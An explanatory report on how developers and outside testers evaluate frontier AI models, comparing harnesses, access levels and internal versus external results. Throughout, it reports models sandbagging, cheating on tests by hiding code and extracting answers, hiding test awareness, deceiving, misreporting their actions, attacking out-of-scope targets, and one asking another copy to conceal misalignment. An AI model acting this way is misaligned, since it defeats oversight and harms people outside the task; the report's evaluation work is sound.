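OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to estimate the worst that others might do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

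The gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding a web browser. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version fell short of experts. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on average and, with browsing, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor.

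Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried other training data and had the model choose between several possible actions at each step, but gained no more than four points. The model had never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It had also already been trained extensively as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as poor use of time.

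OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI's advantage over outsiders lay largely in its training software and private data, since anyone can fine-tune the released weights. But the result is a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their harness was simple and that adding back the biological texts they had filtered out might have helped.

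Together with the unlearning experiments, the results suggest that fine-tuning reveals most when earlier training has suppressed something, in which case it can add tens of points within a few steps. When a developer has already trained a model to use its full ability, even expensive fine-tuning may add little. An outside tester cannot tell in advance which kind of model it has, but a short training run is a fairly cheap way to find out.

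### What helpful-only variants add

Helpful-only variants give outside testers some of this benefit without requiring them to train anything. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that these variants can also reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training suppresses but does not remove.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five helpful-only variants, including three from Anthropic. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. It also often expressed regret after complying, as did Jinx, a variant of the open-weight model Qwen. A tester who assumes that a helpful-only variant never refuses may therefore mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

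The researchers also tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving models an arithmetic test and a goal that a high score would undermine. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. Its reasoning put the assigned goal ahead of accurate answers, while the ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it. The other variants sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less. A tester who could read the chain of thought could catch this, but one who saw only the scores might conclude that the variant was bad at arithmetic.

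Helpful-only variants are even harder to use in tests of a model's character. Jinx sometimes suggested crimes to users or wished for world domination. Most of the variants supported users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests after being told to refuse. When the researchers trained their own models to stop refusing, many of the same problems appeared. They saw no serious misalignment after training on an equal amount of harmless data, so the anti-refusal examples seem to have caused many of the problems.

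This complicates Apollo's argument. If a helpful-only variant shows power-seeking behavior, safety training may have hidden that tendency in the released model, or anti-refusal training may have created it in the variant. Testing only the variant cannot show which explanation is correct.

More careful training can prevent some of the faults. The researchers described the character they wanted and trained models to follow that description, which reduced both the misalignment and the regret. The models still tended to validate delusions, and versions also trained on invented documents about the desired character sandbagged more. An outside tester should therefore measure a variant's refusal rate first, and run some ordinary tasks on both the variant and the released model to compare their abilities.

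### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

The main objection to these experiments is that researchers themselves planted most of the secrets in the models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the method used to plant a secret can change what an audit finds. They retrained 80 published models, each with a hidden decision rule, using a gentler method. The published versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning looked different from the original model's.

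The retrained models regained much of what the others had lost. One tool for reading a model's internal signals tended to help an auditor recover the rule more when the model's general abilities had improved more. In a separate set of 19 models, the same tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Experiments on damaged models may therefore underestimate how much internal access helps auditors.

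Other evidence suggests instead that a planted secret may be easier to find than one that developed gradually, because narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in a model's internal signals. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The two types had the same set of planted behaviours but different training. Nobody knows which type is closer to a frontier model with a natural flaw, so neither rate can be used to estimate the success rate on such a model.

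Detectors may also learn the features of one planted secret and miss another. Goyal and colleagues' probes, with full internal access and the most data, scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and did little better than guessing on one of them. More transcripts usually made results on the other kinds slightly worse, and more internal access did the same for some kinds.

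Sandbagging experiments have the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a password-locked model may give up its ability more easily than one that sandbags to protect a goal, because the goal-protecting model might resist training. But a model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought, and UK AISI's sandbagging models did not need to reason this way.

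Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Apollo describes how Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being tested. The model's chain of thought mentioned this 0.8% of the time, while its internal signals suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. If the internal readings were right, a tester limited to the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. But because the behaviour wasn't planted, there is no known answer to check the readings against, and the probes in UK AISI's game had raised false alarms.

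Experiments that change the model's reasoning give firmer evidence. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. An outsider who could only read the reasoning could have noticed the remarks but not measured their effect. Apollo evaluates models for a fee and would benefit from wider access, but these figures support its argument that some questions can't be answered without it.

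Testers also need enough time and skill to use their access. UK AISI's blue team had model weights, specialists and 240 person-hours, but did not finish its most useful test. AuditBench's agent often did worse with internal tools because it could not separate useful signals from noise. In both cases the investigators knew what sort of problem to look for, but outside testers of a new model usually do not.

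For a short test of dangerous abilities, permission to fine-tune the model looks more useful than access to its internals. Testers can prepare demonstrations for fine-tuning before the access window opens and spend the window on training runs. They cannot fully prepare probes in advance, because they have to train and calibrate them on the model itself. Fine-tuning may also be easier to obtain, since Charnock and colleagues put it in the middle of their three levels of access and full use of activations at the top.

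## The same model scored by its developer and by outsiders

Researchers rarely get to run controlled experiments on a new frontier model. The nearest substitute is to compare the model's score in its developer's preferred setup with its score in an outsider's. The widest recent gap is for GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

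### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves. The benchmark tests general reasoning, not dangerous abilities. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that makes the games, gives results for both harnesses.

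The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model write notes and carry them from one move to the next, but the model loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The other harness, the provider adapter, turns on two features that OpenAI built for its own models. The first keeps the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

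The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high", which is two settings below "max".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
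| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

At equal effort, the harness accounts for 36 to 81 points. Extra compute cannot explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

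The costs would be a problem for many outside testers. All twelve Astra runs cost more than ARC Prize's published limit of $10,000 per run.

OpenAI had already found the two settings in July. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on these games, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says they read the model's attempts and saw that it was working out each game from scratch on every move. The official harness was also dropping the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Outsiders could have read the same attempts, but OpenAI's staff also knew how they had trained the model to use its memory.

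The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, then listed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed the change of harness in a footnote. TNW and other outlets repeated the comparison without the footnote. Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the standard harness, and the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists both models in one column, at 99.95% and 7.78%.

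ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. For a test of dangerous abilities, the adapter score would be the relevant one, since any paying customer can switch on the same two settings. A safety tester who used a neutral harness on a task like this would leave an elicitation gap of at least 37 points and would also pay more to run the test.

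### An older gap with several causes

ARC Prize could attribute the difference to the harness because it kept the model and the games the same. The cause was harder to identify in an earlier dispute. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, on which other models scored below 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, measured about 10%.

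The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had used a large amount of compute for each answer, and Epoch suspected that it had also used a stronger internal harness. The question set had grown from 180 problems to 290. The checkpoint had also changed, because OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Nobody published a test that changed these one at a time, so the 15-point gap can't be divided among them.

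OpenAI's own chart in December had included a lower figure, for o3 with less compute, that was close to Epoch's, so Epoch's result did not show that OpenAI had invented its score. But customers who expected the model that scored 25% got one that scored 10% under ordinary conditions. OpenAI has since reported a score of 97.6% for Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier, so the benchmark has lost most of its use for telling models apart.

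### Biology, cyber security and alignment

Astra's system card includes both internal and outside results, so they can be compared on subjects that matter for safety. Its outside testers include those already introduced and Gray Swan, a firm that tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI.

| Subject | Internal result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
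| Virology questions | 55.8% correct, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | SecureBio: 57.8%, with refusals left out |
| Attacks on hardened software | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular: none on fully hardened targets |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in documents and web pages | 99.79% of attacks failed | Gray Swan: 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
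| Staying within the assigned task | No attacks on a planted target | UK AISI: out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 simulations |
| Remarks about being tested | 9.6% of replayed coding tasks | Apollo: 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on reasoning effort |

Most of the disagreement on virology comes from how refusals were scored. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out, as SecureBio did, raises OpenAI's result from 55.8% to 60.2%. The remaining difference of 2.4 points is small enough to come from chance or from a slightly different checkpoint or question set. Both results are far above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, which is the score of a strong human expert, so they support the same decision.

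The agreement is less independent than it looks, because SecureBio supplied the questions for both tests and a flaw in them would affect both scores. The question set also changes over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes 350 virology questions, while the Astra card a month later describes 322. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found similar differences between companies. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's on o3 used an early version of SecureBio's test with slightly different questions. Google gave the margin of error but left out the human scores, while OpenAI did the reverse.

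In SecureBio's other tests, Astra was the first model that could generate designable proteins within the limits of the task. But it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly.

In cyber security, the developer got stronger results from the model than the outside tester did. OpenAI's "Critical" rating, its highest danger level, depends on whether a model can break into hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no success against fully hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone would not have justified the rating.

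OpenAI's experts gave Astra the Codex harness, the highest reasoning effort, web access, source code and its team of subagents. Irregular's test machines had no public internet access, and its report does not give the harness or the token budget. The targets also differed. In one of Irregular's browser tests, Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have had to break. The two results are compatible, but the tests differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the results how much each difference mattered.

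Gray Swan's result was less favourable to OpenAI. If 0.21% of attacks succeed and repeated attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 15 times should get through about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. Some of the difference is probably due to the question set, because Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that it had selected from its own testing contests. The choice of attacker may also matter. OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red for the internal test. In that test, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan's figure fell only by a factor of three, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%. One would expect this pattern if a model had become especially good at resisting the attacker it trained against, although the two measures are not identical.

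The alignment results differ even more. OpenAI gave Astra hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible, and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it. UK AISI also used difficult hacking exercises, but in its simulation someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into open-source projects. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

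The most likely cause of the difference here is the question set. OpenAI tested two planted services, while UK AISI offered a much wider choice of victims. UK AISI warns that Astra often suspected the simulation was not real, so it might behave better on a real network. OpenAI warns that its result of zero is weak evidence about other situations. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, 0.063% of them produced serious flags. The same document therefore contains three rates for roughly the same fault, from zero to 12%, and all three could be correct for the situations tested.

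Even OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the planted-target test differ. The launch announcement gives 48.2%, and the system card gives 55.4%.

OpenAI and Apollo counted the model's remarks about being tested in different settings, which explains much of the gap between their figures. OpenAI used replays of its employees' ordinary work, while Apollo used scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception, which probably look more like tests. Apollo's figure also rose with reasoning effort, from 41.1% at the second-highest level to 50.6% at the highest.

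Insiders and outsiders agreed more often about whether Astra differed from the previous model. OpenAI and Irregular found a large rise in hacking ability. OpenAI and Apollo found less deception, and OpenAI and UK AISI found that Astra had much more control over its written reasoning. These comparisons depend less on the test setup, but they do not help a developer whose safety rules use an absolute threshold.

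### Harness guides and their cost

Developers can reduce these gaps by telling outsiders how to get the most from a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends choosing the harness to fit the claim:

- To find out what a model can do at its best, testers should use the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget a capable user would have.
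- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, with either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should match the attacker they have in mind, including any harness that attacker would build.

OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific advice on maximum elicitation. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex rather than rely only on a stripped-down interface. The advice matters for dangerous abilities as well as puzzle games, since GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction. The playbook also recommends that testers report their budgets and the expected cost of each success, and that they call the result a lower bound if scores are still rising when the budget runs out.

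Such a guide could save a team with a week or less for testing several days of trial and error. But a tester who copies the developer's setup may also copy its mistakes, and a second test is most useful when it can fail in different ways from the first.

ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, shows how this could happen. Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's run, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. It scored 39.0% on a version built from flaws disclosed after its training data ended, though a difference in scoring may account for part of the drop. An outsider who reran the original test with OpenAI's settings would probably have got 100% too, which would have seemed to confirm OpenAI's result.

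Developers' incentives are another reason for caution. OpenAI looked for better settings after its model did badly on a public benchmark, where a higher score is good publicity. A developer has much less reason to look after a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, because a higher one could mean a delay or more safeguards. OpenAI's guide may therefore cover the work customers pay for more thoroughly than the abilities that safety testers care about. The developer's product is also not always the best harness. In METR's earlier comparison, GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own software.

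Testers can limit the problem by borrowing the harness but keeping their own questions and scoring. UK AISI did something like this with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a way past the model's safeguards, then used Codex to build a harness that applied the same trick throughout long hacking sessions. The trick worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Independent scoring can also change results considerably. In METR's review of GPT-5.4, the initial results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI notes that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers read the attempts and threw out successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

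A tester with enough time can also run both setups and publish both scores, as ARC Prize now does. The difference between the scores directly measures part of the elicitation gap. But when access lasts three days, every repeated run takes time from tests the developer has not already done.

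## What outside testers concluded, and what they declined to conclude

Outside testers who find no danger still have to decide how much to conclude from that. METR could conclude very little from its first pre-release test, which covered GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023 and is the oldest entry in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown without human help. The team could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. GPT-4 failed in preliminary experiments, but OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that the final version had improved on some of the limitations that had held earlier versions back. The negative result therefore applied to a weaker model than the one OpenAI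 released.

### GPT-5 and the developer's assurances

By August 2025 METR had far more information and access. OpenAI gave it all the background information it requested about GPT-5 and let it read the model's reasoning in some tests. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and spread outside human control. METR thought these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

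The main measurement behind these conclusions was GPT-5's time horizon, which METR usually measures at a 50% success rate and UK AISI at 80%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval 65 minutes to 4.5 hours), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that the cause was a lack of ability rather than a faulty setup.

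METR also checked the model's reasoning for evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. An AI monitor built on o4-mini read the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear sign of it. People who read some of the reasoning noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task, though in others it guessed wrong. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the monitoring caught many cases of cheating. GPT-5's reasoning about being tested gave METR a new reason to doubt that the model behaved the same way outside tests.

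A model's reasoning is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to hide what it is doing. METR could not see how OpenAI had trained GPT-5, so it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The table summarises the published answers and what changed when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's attestations for GPT-5 | Change for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
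|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or distort the results. | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | None |
| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage had not jumped. | Its capabilities matched the growth in training compute, and its reasoning was no harder to monitor than METR would assume. | None |
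| METR's results fitted OpenAI's own evidence. | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance. | OpenAI had shared any such technique or tool with METR. |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to commit sabotage inside OpenAI. | None published | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight. |

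METR said this information gave it much more confidence than in earlier pre-release tests. It acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests, which included no rigorous countermeasures. But it thought doing so unnoticed would take an unlikely leap in ability, and it saw no sign of one in OpenAI's answers. METR's conclusion therefore depended on those answers. If OpenAI had been wrong about the training, both the test scores and the reasoning METR had read would have been weaker evidence.

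In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had assumed OpenAI's answers were true and had not independently verified them. Outsiders could check some of those answers if they had more access. For instance, fine-tuning can reveal a suppressed ability, and METR expected to need more fine-tuning as models approached dangerous levels. Only OpenAI knows whether it holds evidence that contradicts METR's results.

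The new answer about elicitation is more useful than the old one because METR can try a technique that OpenAI has shared. But both cover only techniques OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI found only in July 2026 that two settings would almost triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so an honest answer in June would have left them out.

METR narrowed the scope of its assessment as OpenAI's attestations grew. It did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was aligned, or whether people could misuse it, for example to make weapons. It also left out most kinds of sabotage inside the developer, which it had assessed for GPT-5. METR had found deciding which kinds to cover difficult, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with OpenAI.

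Timing also limited what testers could conclude. A model can speed up AI research or cause harm as soon as its developer uses it internally, and it can be stolen before launch. METR noted that if it had found such a danger in GPT-5, the best time to add protections would have passed before it received the model. It therefore tried to make its conclusions cover future models too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the dangers it was studying. Its later estimate for GPT-5.4, about 6 hours, fell within the projection. But METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in compute could break the trend, and it had no independent way to foresee either.

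Specialist testers drew narrower conclusions about GPT-5. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, gave the model 50 turns for each hacking challenge. It solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give a moderately skilled attacker limited help. That judgement rested heavily on the four hard challenges and a low turn limit. The limit may not have lowered the scores much, however, because models of that period gained less from larger budgets than later ones did.

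### When Apollo gave no assessment

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in more than 180 simulated environments and found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about what a grader would want, and it showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. This suggests that it behaved better when it suspected a test. Apollo said this made it harder to tell a real aversion to deception from an effort to pass the test.

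The choice of test also affected which model looked more honest. In one scenario from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, or 21% when the prompt emphasized its goal more strongly. o3 did so in no more than 1% of runs, even though it was more deceptive than GPT-5 across the full set of tests. GPT-5's helpful-only variant lied in at least 93% of runs.

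Six months later, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because, according to miclchen's list, adequate experiments would have taken too long. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to the model's high awareness of being tested. The two explanations are consistent. If a model recognises ordinary tests, testers have to build and check ones it does not recognise, and Apollo had less than two weeks before the release.

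According to the critique, Anthropic treated this outcome as a minor procedural matter when it should have been alarmed. Because Apollo drew no conclusion, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without the outside judgement on scheming that Apollo usually provides, though the lack of a conclusion was not evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's own tests faced the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) carried out a broad alignment assessment, which covered sabotage and awareness of evaluations. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic reported that the model said less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but that other analysis, some of it external, suggested it could often recognise tests without saying so.

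Apollo's choice was probably better for readers than a formal report with weak results, which they might have found reassuring. It also showed the limits of the short test. A tester that depends on developers for income, as Apollo does, has some commercial reason to deliver a report even when the results are weak.

In March 2026, METR reviewed the written arguments in Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that it had missed more.

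In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR had seen some non-public material. In the original version of its review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. METR was judging the argument, not measuring the risk, so the risk could still have been low. The review appeared after the model's February release, so it could influence later decisions but not that one.

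### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with much of the access that outside testers ask for. It had the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, a wider assessment of developers' internal use of AI.

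METR ran the model on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task ruled out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

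To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. To estimate *h*, METR needs reliable results on tasks long enough for the model to start failing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of these, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

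| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is about 24 times the lowest and far longer than the longest task in the suite. When METR excluded the cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

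Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success had raised METR's estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR said that its conclusions would not change.

None of the three methods shows what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task properly, while counting every cheat as a success credits it with solutions it never produced. METR's standard method makes sense for comparing models, but the 11.3-hour estimate is a poor basis for ruling out danger. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

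METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, because it would be wrong only if the model were far ahead of its competitors. But METR's own test could not support it, and an error in OpenAI's scores could have misled both organisations.

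Deeper access did not produce a usable measurement because the main problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A railfree version addresses refusals rather than cheating. Reading the chain of thought could help METR recognise cheating, but could not show how well the model would have done without cheating. METR would have needed tasks without loopholes, or new runs with clearer instructions. It noted that harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Outside testers control both, but need time to revise them and repeat the test.

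Wider access also did not raise scores in SecureBio's work on GPT-5. On SecureBio's virology questions, the ordinary model scored 41.4% and a helpful-only variant scored 37.7%. On questions about human pathogens, they scored 53.7% and 42.9%. A tester with only the helpful-only variant would therefore have underestimated the model. Refusals were rare on these tests, so testing the variant could reveal little, and the two checkpoints were from different dates.

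OpenAI's internal monitoring found incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, and OpenAI shared them with METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

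The strength of the argument depends on how similar the faults are, and monitoring that catches clumsy cheating might not catch careful deception. METR recognised this and said that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Transformer pointed to a possible early sign in Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This could mean that the model noticed tests less often, or that it noticed them without saying so.

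By September, OpenAI and Apollo had both found less deception in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. Either better training or better concealment could explain that. METR had already said that nobody could settle the question through a traditional pre-release test, because settling it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Who caught what

OpenAI credits outsiders with several changes. Before it released GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connections to other services for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that can hijack a model. They reported 47 findings, 10 of which OpenAI judged notable. OpenAI fixed some of the problems before release and planned further work on others. In all, more than 400 outside testers and experts worked over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each.

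OpenAI also changed the final process for its worst-case test of gpt-oss in response to comments from outside reviewers. For several weeks, it had shared transcripts with them, along with details of how it was fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR also published a summary of its own advice. Readers can therefore compare what a reviewer recommended with what the developer did, which is seldom possible with a pre-release test.

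OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cites a programme of internal and external attacks, followed by fixes, as part of its evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence does not show how many of the weaknesses outsiders found.

Some outside findings clearly went beyond those of the developers' own teams. METR found examples of minor misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and UK AISI found a fault in GPT-5.5's safeguards that OpenAI later said it had fixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cyber tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol.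 The developers may already have known about this kind of behaviour, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models breaking out of test environments in their own work.

These findings concern safeguards and behaviour, and none is a dangerous capability that the internal team had overlooked. Outsiders may have found such capabilities without publishing them, but short, restricted tests are also less likely to produce this kind of finding than any other.

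Internal tests led to the two largest interventions. In August 2026, OpenAI said its evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model in September.

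OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for instructions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the deception as the model failing to report accurately what it had done.

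The decision is strong evidence that an internal team can stop a release, even one only weeks away. Outsiders can learn less from it about the standard OpenAI applied, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar faults. According to Transformer, in a replay of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 task in 400. An outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same test to see how much worse it was.

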